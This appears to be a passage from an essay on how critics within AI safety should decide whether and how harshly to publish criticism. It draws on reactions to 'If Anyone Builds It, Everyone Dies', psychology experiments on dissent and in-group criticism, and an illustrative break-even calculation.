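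Some people in the field were tempted to praise Yudkowsky and Soares's book because any attention to AI risk might help. Collier refused, because different stories about how AI takes over lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban owning more than eight of the best graphics processors of 2024 without international monitoring, while companies train their largest models on tens of thousands. Collier says mainstream safety organisations think this would mean giving up valuable work for a policy that governments can't carry out, and that would wreck the world economy if they did.

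In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls his own review of the book "highly positive". According to Collier, he and Scott Alexander both recommended it to general readers, though they were much less sure of its main claim. Mowshowitz reported that the book had reached eighth place among nonfiction on Apple Books. Criticism from insiders evidently didn't stop people from buying it, although it might have sold better if the whole field had supported it.

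In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander finds it odd that each side is convinced that the message it already favored is also the best publicity. Moderates expect a cautious message to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI expects the public to be sick of hedging and perhaps ready to act if someone makes the case plainly. Because each side's expectations match its preferences, its confidence is weak evidence about the public.

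### What a colleague and a donor heard

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a short review on Twitter. He called the book's proposed ban extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful, and a distraction from more practical measures. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He interpreted MacAskill as more or less telling governments to sit back and let superintelligence happen.

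MacAskill replied that this was not his view. He put the chance of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent and wanted people to pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down when it begins to improve itself. He had written in the review that the risk was "enormously important", but Bensinger had hardly noticed the phrase. Because Bensinger remembered MacAskill as unusually optimistic, he thought it might be a polite way to describe a one-in-ten-thousand chance, perhaps included to show that MacAskill was no sceptic and so strengthen his criticism. Bensinger later allowed that it might instead be an Oxford philosopher's way of calling the situation insane.

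Buck Shlegeris told Bensinger that the misreading had shocked him. He asked AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with the review, and they also judged the summary unfair. Bensinger accepted that he had got MacAskill wrong, but still expected most readers of the review to get a similar impression. He said they wouldn't learn from it that MacAskill thought the situation frightening or the companies reckless. He wanted critics to stress such points of agreement more, especially when writing for a hundred thousand people on Twitter. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to make near-certain extinction their central claim, so a reviewer could fairly respond to it.

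Bensinger, a specialist, read MacAskill's review and concluded that MacAskill was relaxed about an AI takeover, which MacAskill in fact fears. A busy official may well make the same mistake. Bensinger is a weak stand-in for the ordinary reader because he admitted relying on an outdated idea of MacAskill's views, but outsiders have outdated ideas too.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also recounts the most expensive loss of credibility described in these disputes. The year before, MacAskill had tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety who took the risk of takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double the field's philanthropic funding. The conversation failed because this person equated AI safety with stopping AI development, which they thought would never happen, and was annoyed at having to hear an idea they found so dumb. MacAskill guessed that an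 article Yudkowsky had written for TIME was a big part of the reason.

This account is second-hand, and MacAskill is guessing at the cause. Even if he is right, the donor objected to one faction's proposal, not to the field's quarrels, and seems not to have known that much of the field rejects the proposal too. Louder disagreement with Yudkowsky might have saved the donation. MacAskill remained unsure whether the pessimists' message was doing more good than harm.

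### How the press handled it

In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) told Guardian readers that Yudkowsky and Soares don't represent the scientific consensus. He recalled failed predictions of disaster, from Malthus on population to the Y2K bug, and an old claim by Yudkowsky that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Yet he thought someone could be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial predictor of doom and still be right, and he warned readers that they had every incentive to disbelieve the book.

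The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that when a book predicts everyone's death, the only thing that matters is whether it is correct. In Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) treats the argument as unresolved. Transformer's *Book Review* is more critical, arguing that the book's flaws weaken a warning the world needs and that Yudkowsky and Soares describe their policies in the most shocking way possible. According to the review, they had no need to talk about bombing data centres, because all international agreements rest on an implied threat of force.

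These reviewers took the lack of consensus as a reason to examine the claim. They were less forgiving of Yudkowsky's failed predictions and his style. Book reviewers are supposed to weigh arguments, so we can't infer from their reviews how a news reporter with a few hundred words, or an official with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting, would treat the same dispute.

Disagreement can also show that people in a field think for themselves, which makes what they agree on more believable. MacAskill thinks the arguments in the book are poor, so his belief that the danger is real is arguably more credible than that of someone who accepts everything MIRI publishes. But this only helps if the audience hears both his criticism and his concern about the danger, and Bensinger heard only one of them.

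Disputes meant for insiders also last longer than their participants might expect. In December 2025, Kraus began his review with "Death with Dignity", which Yudkowsky had posted for LessWrong readers on April Fool's Day three and a half years earlier. Kraus was using it to introduce Yudkowsky to people who work on national security.

### Experiments on disagreement between experts

Experiments can separate the effect of a dispute from the effects of everything else people know about AI, which reviews and anecdotes can't do. Researchers have run some relevant experiments, but on other subjects.

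Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what they were told about scientists' agreement on an environmental problem. Hearing about even modest dissent made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. The effect didn't depend on respondents' social or economic position. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that scientists agreed.

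If the public makes the same assumption about AI risk, any visible dispute will reduce support for the field somewhat. But people who follow the news even a little know that prominent AI scientists disagree about the danger, so one more argument between safety researchers may make little difference. Soares's dissent is also different from that of sceptical environmental scientists, because they tell the public that a problem is small or absent, whereas he says that the problem is worse than his colleagues think. People who understood his position might support stronger action, but those who noticed only that researchers disagree would probably react like the Americans in the survey.

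Psychology provides a closer parallel, because psychologists told the public that much of their own field's work was unreliable. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Wingen and colleagues told some participants that only 39 of 100 psychological studies had held up when repeated. These participants trusted psychologists much less than those told of an 83 per cent success rate. In *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, Anvari and Lakens (2018) studied 1,129 people, mostly Europeans. One group read about failed replications, a second also read about bad research practices, and a third read about both of these and about reforms. All three groups trusted past research less than people who read about none of these things, and reading about the reforms didn't restore trust. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* suggests that this may be because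 the short texts used in the earlier experiments said too little about the reforms.

Public attacks on safety research could well reduce trust in safety researchers in the same way. Whether this harms their cause depends on which of their claims people stop believing. People who stop believing a safety team's warnings may conclude that AI is harmless, while those who stop believing its reassurances may conclude that AI companies are not ready to build what they are building, which many pessimist critics would welcome. The psychology experiments can't show which of these would happen, because they measured trust in a field whose findings few people's lives depend on.

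### Whether extremists make moderates look reasonable

Some people hope that the pessimists help their colleagues just by being more extreme. A minister who has heard Yudkowsky demand a worldwide halt may find mandatory safety tests mild. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Each person first read about a campaign group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either in homes and cars over fifteen years or altogether within one year, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees'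 cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

| Support for the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group violent or disruptive | First group's aims moderate | First group's aims radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 5.11 | 5.15 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

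(The figures for aims are simple averages of the means that Simpson and colleagues report.)

When the first group used radical tactics, the moderate group became more popular, because it seemed less extreme by comparison and people identified with it more. The gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in both experiments. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, disruptive tactics lowered support for the first group by almost a full point on the 7-point scale and raised support for the moderates by a quarter of a point.

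Radical aims did almost nothing for the moderates. This weakens the case for hoping that Yudkowsky makes other safety researchers look reasonable, because the pessimist critics are radical mainly in what they want. They pursue it by writing books and posts and talking to officials. Their talk of bombing data centres is a proposal for governments to enforce a treaty, not for campaigners to attack anything, though it may sound like a radical tactic.

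Later results are mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave invented newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. In the British study, about a university cutting sustainable food from its menus, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American study, about fracking, it lowered support for the radicals. Feinberg and Willer had also worked on three earlier experiments, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. The paper reports that such tactics are good for publicity but reduced support for the cause by making people identify less with the movement. Simpson and colleagues found no such harm to the wider cause in their experiments.

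Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design also favoured the moderates. People read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. After a longer gap, they might remember only that the movement uses radical tactics. The researchers also expect moderates to gain more if they openly distance themselves from the radicals, and to gain less, or even lose, if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. Both things happened to AI safety in the autumn of 2025, when Collier and MacAskill publicly explained how they differed from Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize presented him as the community's central figure.

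The radicals in these experiments were also fighting meat producers and oil companies. They never told the public that the moderate group's work was useless, as pessimist critics often say of prosaic safety research. To test the effect of such attacks, someone could repeat the climate experiment with two AI safety groups and add a condition where the radical group attacks the moderate one. The study would need to ask people how dangerous they think AI is as well as how much they trust each group, because an attack could easily lower trust without changing people's views of the danger.

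## How to decide whether and how to publish a criticism

A critic can decide what to ask for, whom to address, whether to name anyone and how harsh to be, but can't control how colleagues will react. It makes sense to settle the tone last, because the right tone depends on who has to act on the criticism. Critics are often annoyed already, which makes it tempting to start with the tone.

### The change and the people who could make it

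A critic who just calls research worthless hasn't told anyone what to do differently. A researcher needs to know where the plan goes wrong, while a funder needs to know what to fund instead and how to tell whether it is any good. People also criticise to vent frustration or to feel superior, and a critic who can't name the change they want should suspect one of these motives.

Some readers of Wentworth's postmortem were unsure what he wanted, and one asked in a comment whom he hoped to convince, if not the researchers he was criticising. Much of his advice was about recruitment, so the obvious answer was the people who run training programmes and fund beginners.

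In *The Tale of Alice Almost*, Sarah Constantin considers how to treat someone who is nearly right. Her imaginary Alice practises some virtue better than about 99 per cent of people but still has clear failings. Constantin thinks the right treatment depends on what the critic is trying to achieve:

| Goal | How to treat Alice |
|---|---|
| Raise standards among the general public | Praise and promote her, even if she gets small things wrong |
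| Raise standards in a community where she is typical | Criticise her privately if you know her, and explain publicly why the usual behaviour isn't good enough |
| Uphold a rule the community already has | Say openly that she broke it, and apply the usual penalty |
| Form a smaller group with higher standards | Criticise people like her publicly and often, and be more insulting if you like |
| Bring more people into the community | Support her, and don't make a public issue of her failings |
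| Stop her from lowering the community's standards | Treat her as an opponent and try to keep her from gaining power |

Suppose Alice urges parents to vaccinate their children but gets a minor fact wrong. Someone who wants more children vaccinated should still spread her message, but someone who trains vaccine researchers should correct her.

To a pessimist critic, an interpretability researcher who fears extinction but works on the wrong problem is an Alice. Constantin advises praising this researcher if the critic wants voters to take AI risk seriously, and explaining what the work leaves out if the critic wants better research. Wentworth wanted a mostly separate community for the core problems. Constantin allows the most insulting language for that goal, because the critic is mainly addressing people who are already better than Alice. Wentworth's tone therefore suited one of his aims,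 but the researchers he was insulting could also read the post.

Constantin also warns against expressing outrage at behaviour that is normal in a community. If nearly everyone does what Alice does, readers don't know that anything is wrong with it, so the critic first has to explain why it is wrong. Wentworth left most of that explanation to other posts. Treating Alice as an opponent is the riskiest choice, since it gives her a reason to work against the critic. Constantin advises against doing this hastily, because the critic may lose a chance to talk with her and reach agreement.

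One commenter objected that people differ in many virtues, so hardly anyone is nearly perfect in all the ones a group cares about. The commenter also thought Constantin had ignored how attacking Alice affects the critic's own reputation. Constantin also assumes that the critic can tell who has more of the virtue, but in AI safety, pessimist critics and prosaic researchers disagree about that.

### Trying private criticism

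Private criticism gives the critic a chance to discover a misunderstanding and lets the other person change course without an audience. It isn't always gentler than public criticism, as Turner's conversation with Soares showed, but it is usually worth trying first, because a critic can publish later but can't take back a post that people have read.

Someone who doesn't answer a criticism hasn't necessarily rejected it. One LessWrong user commented on a researcher's post hoping for a discussion, but none followed. The user suspected that polite phrasing had made serious disagreements sound minor. Someone else thought it more likely that the researcher hadn't realised the user wanted a discussion, and suggested asking more questions.

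Early readers can also show a critic which parts of an argument nobody understands. One writer who had argued publicly for alternatives to alignment research later regretted not waiting, because people in their own circle found the argument extremely unintuitive. The writer now has more one-to-one calls with researchers, because calls leave more room to clarify and rephrase. Two scholars who criticised the methods of existential risk research showed their paper to more than twenty reviewers before publishing its 28th version. They had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. They still expected many people to disagree with several of their points, however they phrased them.

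Critics can also publish a debate they had in private. In December 2022, Christiano debated how hard alignment is on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, who doubted that anyone would solve it. A lightly edited transcript was later published with a summary. Readers could see both positions in the debaters' own words, unlike in Soares's review of his colleagues' plans, which used imaginary dialogues.

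Private criticism can achieve nothing more once the other person understands the objection and still disagrees, or agrees but has no power to act. At that point, the critic should write for new readers.

### Why groups listen to their own members

People tolerate criticism of their group better from another member than from an outsider, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments on the effect. *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) investigates why it happens in three more.

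Knowing a group well doesn't seem to make an outsider's criticism much more welcome. Hornsey's team showed Australians criticisms of Australia and varied who had supposedly made them. The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004) reports that foreigners who had lived in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never been there. Hornsey found similar patterns among Muslims and university students. He thought it naive to expect people to judge a criticism only by its content.

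Wentworth could count as either a member or an outsider. He has worked on alignment for years and publishes where other alignment researchers do. But someone who trains language models at a company may see him as a theorist attacking experimenters. If AI safety divides further into camps, critics will lose some of the tolerance people give their own side, even if their arguments stay the same. If the Australian result carries over, a theorist who learns a lot about interpretability may not get a much better hearing.

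The audience also matters. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders. In an experiment by other psychologists, critics from inside the group were received better than outsiders in private, but the difference disappeared when the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience. Other researchers found that people sometimes reported more defensiveness towards inside critics, but not outside ones, when their own group could see their responses. A LessWrong post has all these disadvantages, because outsiders can read it and the people it criticises have to answer in front of their colleagues.

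Public attention can also help. According to *Who says we are bad people?* (2010), people may respond surprisingly well to an outsider's criticism when doing nothing could make others think badly of them. This seems more likely to help with criticism of AI companies, which need customers and governments to trust them, than with criticism of a researcher who thinks the critic is wrong about alignment.

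A critic's past behaviour also affects how people receive a criticism. In *Responses to within‐group criticism*, Tarrant and Campbell compared critics who had followed one of their group's norms with critics who had broken it. In both studies, people judged the norm-breakers more harshly for criticising the group. Someone who has often ignored a research community's customs may do better to ask a respected member to make the same point or co-sign it.

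These findings are suggestive at best. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the classic studies had too few participants to be reliable, and measured what people said when their answers had no consequences. Most of the groups studied were also quite unlike a research field. AI safety researchers often say they welcome criticism, but nobody seems to have tested whether this makes them less defensive.

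### Naming people or judging the field

A critic who names a person or a plan makes errors easier to correct. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* goes through the main approaches and the people behind them. It credits Christiano with useful ideas and expresses respect for him, but describes his current work as trying to solve alignment through "galaxy-brained math proofs". Its reason for doubting this approach is that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough tricks rather than sophisticated theory, so progress in aligning these systems will probably come the same way. The post also exempts his organisation's work on testing AI systems. Christiano therefore knows which of his projects the criticism is about, and could reply that the history is wrong or that alignment is different.

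By contrast, hardly anyone can answer a claim that most of the field is worthless. Each reader has to guess whether it covers their own project, and conscientious people may be the most likely to assume it does.

Some faults do belong to a whole field, though. An OpenAI employee once argued that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Partly because the topic was sensitive, the employee kept the discussion abstract, but listed behaviour that readers could recognise, such as raising a lot of money and favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants. The employee explained why this would provoke resistance and recommended paying more attention to legitimacy. One reader instead suggested that the community get better at winning power struggles. A critic can be specific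 without naming anyone, but readers will decide for themselves how to respond.

Constantin would usually leave out names unless the person is a famous public figure. That is a good rule for junior researchers, who have little influence over the field and a lot to lose. It works less well for published research, since readers can't check a criticism of a paper they can't identify. A critic can name the paper and quote its main claim without discussing anyone's character.

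Some experimental evidence supports keeping character out of a criticism. Rösler et al. (2021) suggest that people may be less defensive about a failure of competence than about a failure of morality, even when the critic is an outsider. "This plan doesn't explain how honesty would survive a large gain in ability" is about competence, while Wentworth's claim that researchers flinch from hard problems and then rationalise is closer to an accusation of cowardice. One reader said that armchair psychology about opponents' failings was their least favourite kind of LessWrong post.

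Vague adjectives cause similar trouble. One critic used the word "bad" in a title to describe the models behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of future AI development that Kokotajlo helped to write. A commenter on *Please reconsider your use of adjectives* complained that the word didn't specify what was wrong with the models, and said the title could have called them "misleading" if that was what the critic thought. Readers can check whether a model is misleading, though the word is hardly kinder than "bad".

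### Whether a critic needs an alternative

During an argument about the postmortem, a theorist said that most alignment researchers ignored several "defeaters", problems that would ruin any plan that left them unsolved. One was that interpretability examines AI at the wrong level of detail, like someone who tries to understand arithmetic by studying a calculator's transistors for years, when studying arithmetic directly would be much easier.

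Another participant doubted this and brought up heredity. Children look like mixtures of their parents, but biologists couldn't have explained that by classifying noses and eyebrows. They needed to know about genes and how genes affect the body. The theorist replied that the more relevant problem was how bodies come to have features such as noses at all. Neither persuaded the other, but they had something to argue about because the theorist had made the objection concrete.

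A participant asked how the theorist's preferred approach would lead to a training method or anything else of practical use. The theorist refused to say, replying that one can know something won't work without knowing what would. That is true, just as someone can find an error in a proof without having a better proof. But researchers have to work on something, so they compare their current project with the others available to them. If a critic suggests no alternative, people who accept the criticism may reasonably continue their current work or leave technical research altogether.

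A third participant made the theorist's demand easier to meet. This person said that work that ignores the defeaters may still be useful, perhaps by preventing some earlier disaster, but that somebody has to deal with them eventually. A critic who agrees could ask researchers to state which defeaters their plan leaves to others, which they could do without abandoning the plan.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise the ILIAD conference that Wentworth admired, has spent much of his time on practical alternatives. Since the first conference in 2024, he and his colleagues have announced two more, along with meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026 they added an intensive course, fellowships and plans for an alignment journal. These announcements don't show how good the research is. But the physics student who could find only MATS in December 2024 would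 now have somewhere else to apply, and a critic who wants more theory can direct readers to these programmes.

### The dispute over Wentworth's tone

Gietelink Oldenziel shared some of Wentworth's worries and was flattered by the praise for ILIAD, but he didn't want the conference to become part of an "alignment culture war". He thought it silly to dismiss most mainstream work. He was excited about sparse autoencoders, considered AI debate vitally important, and suspected that alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour influenced policy more than long theoretical essays did. He also feared that Wentworth would antagonise people and make it harder to win support for the theoretical work they both wanted more of.

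His own response wasn't entirely gentle. Under the postmortem, he posted a parody of its story about Sam, Eliezer and Paul. In the parody, a physicist called John can either engage carefully with other researchers or dismiss them provocatively. He chooses to dismiss them because careful engagement would require him to understand their work.

A defender of Wentworth thought the post's antagonism was more or less necessary, because the post needed writing and it wasn't reasonable to ask him to write it much less harshly. The defender also objected to Gietelink Oldenziel calling the post uninformed, since Wentworth had openly assumed that most alignment research is worthless and sent doubters elsewhere for the arguments. Another commenter said that the mainstream wins by default, so anyone who expects its victory to kill everyone has to argue against it.

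That is a good reason to criticise the mainstream, but not to insult the people in it. The first defence is stronger, because writing carefully takes time, and a harsh post may have been better than none if those were the only realistic options. But Wentworth could have asked a friend to edit it. A third commenter, who wanted more theoretical research, thought Wentworth could have softened the tone without losing much substance, but still saw value in people speaking harsh truths as they see them.

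Wentworth told the researchers he was criticising that he was treating them like children and saying "quiet please, the grownups are talking". He could easily have cut that line without weakening his argument about selection. But he couldn't have cut the claim that researchers flinch without losing half of his explanation, and that claim would hurt in any wording. A critic editing a draft can ask of each harsh sentence whether a reader would learn less without it.

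Wentworth lost some credibility by being harsh. One reader found the postmortem so exaggerated that they treated all its arguments as somewhat suspect, though they invited others to prove them wrong. The harshness also helped some people. A reader who had worked on the hard version of the problem alone and without funding, and had burned out several times, felt "extremely validated" by Wentworth's account of the incentives. A supportive commenter offered to talk at length with anyone who thought the post was unfair to them. Other critics could easily make the same offer, which gives people who feel insulted an alternative to leaving or writing an angry reply.

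None of these commenters said that the tone had made them change jobs. They said what they liked and disliked, which may be a poor guide to what they did afterwards.

Other disputes suggest that aggression can start a useful discussion but seldom helps it progress. One researcher apologised for "weirdly aggressive tangents" in a LessWrong thread about MIRI. The thread went well anyway, and the researcher thought Shah had expressed the same outside view of MIRI better and without aggression. A reviewer of another LessWrong post, about why experts disagree on how hard alignment is, thought its confrontational tone had probably prevented progress. But the reviewer also suspected that the resulting quarrel had inspired a later series of dialogues, which went much better. In both cases calmer people contributed most of what was useful, and a critic can't count on such people joining the discussion.

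*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* got a better reception. One reader praised it for explaining its disagreements, unlike critics who had claimed that almost everyone in alignment was insane. The reader thought that claim was probably false and extremely unconvincing. Another reader found hope in the post's estimate that there were 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people making AI more capable, because it meant that humanity hadn't really tried yet.

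Tone matters less if critics follow the advice of Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream approach. In a comment that Gietelink Oldenziel quoted with permission, Shai said that people who reject the mainstream should show that they are right or do the work better themselves. Turning an idea into an experiment or a model helps convince others and helps researchers notice when they have fooled themselves with beautiful philosophy. He warned critics, including himself, against settling permanently into the role of the outsider who says interesting things but makes no progress.

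Shai's advice suits someone who claims to have a better interpretability method. It is harder to follow for someone who, like Soares, thinks we can't learn from present systems whether a method will work on much more capable ones. A theorist can still solve a small version of a problem, or prove that a popular method fails under stated conditions.

### A break-even calculation

A critic who has settled these points still has to decide whether publishing is worth it. The following example uses invented numbers to show what the decision depends on.

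Suppose a harsh post reaches 500 researchers, of whom 20 move to the work the critic recommends and 15 leave the field. If the mainstream is right, each person's current work is worth 1 and the recommended work is worth 0.2. If the critic is right, the current work is worth 0 and the recommended work is worth 1.

If the critic is right, each of the 20 who move adds 1, and the 15 who leave take nothing with them, so the post gains 20. If the critic is wrong, each of the 20 loses 0.8, or 16 in all, and the 15 departures lose another 15. The total loss is 31. If *p* is the probability that the critic is right, the post breaks even when

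20 × *p* = 31 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 31/51, so on these numbers the critic should publish only if they are more than about 61 per cent likely to be right.

The effect of a softer tone depends on whom it influences. It might halve the number of people who leave while persuading just as many to move, or it might halve both numbers because fewer people notice the post. The last two columns show the average result for a critic who is 50 or 90 per cent likely to be right:

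| Version of the post | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability | Average result at 50% | Average result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 20 | 31 | 0.61 | −5.5 | 14.9 |
| Softer, half as many leave | 20 | 23.5 | 0.54 | −1.8 | 15.7 |
| Softer, half as many leave and half as many move | 10 | 15.5 | 0.61 | −2.8 | 7.5 |

Softening the post lowers the break-even point only if it reduces departures by a larger proportion than useful moves. The table also suggests why confident critics resist advice about tone. A critic who is 90 per cent sure gains less than one point if a softer version keeps more people in the field, but loses about half the benefit if fewer people pay attention. Even a small risk that readers will ignore a softer post therefore gives such a critic a strong reason to write a harsh one.

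The critic also sees no loss in departures if the work really is worthless, while someone in the mainstream counts each one as the loss of a useful researcher. They could agree that 15 people will leave and still disagree about whether it matters, because they disagree about the value of those people's research. Better data on morale or recruitment wouldn't settle this. Marks and Ngo had the same difficulty when arguing about whether safety work had done more harm than good.

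### Costs that both sides should count

Some costs don't depend on whose research is better, and a critic should count them even if they are sure they are right.

- **People who would have changed their minds later.** Suppose that, if the critic is right, a quarter of the 15 who leave would eventually have seen it for themselves and moved to the alternative. Losing them costs the critic's own side 3.75, so the gain falls to 16.25 and the break-even probability rises to about 0.66.
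- **Time.** If 500 people each spend two hours reading and arguing about a post, they use up 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of one person's work. The critic may not get the discussion they wanted, either. Ngo was frustrated that the most popular comment under *What just happened?* barely engaged with what he had written.
- **Support for the alternative.** Theorists need money, students and sometimes jobs from people who do mainstream research. If those people come to associate theory with contempt, other theorists will pay for it, including those who objected to the tone.
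- **Corrections.** Steinhardt's warning about feared leaders applies to critics too. A critic who hears about fewer of their own mistakes may go on to publish something worse.

Saying nothing can also do harm, and both prosaic researchers and their critics should count that harm. The community's long silence about AI companies, which Ngo describes in *What just happened?*, is one example. Even someone who thinks Ngo is wrong about alignment research can agree that bad arguments last longer when nobody challenges them. If the critic in the example never publishes the post, the 20 researchers who would have moved because of it will stay where they are. If the critic is right, the field then loses what the post would have gained.
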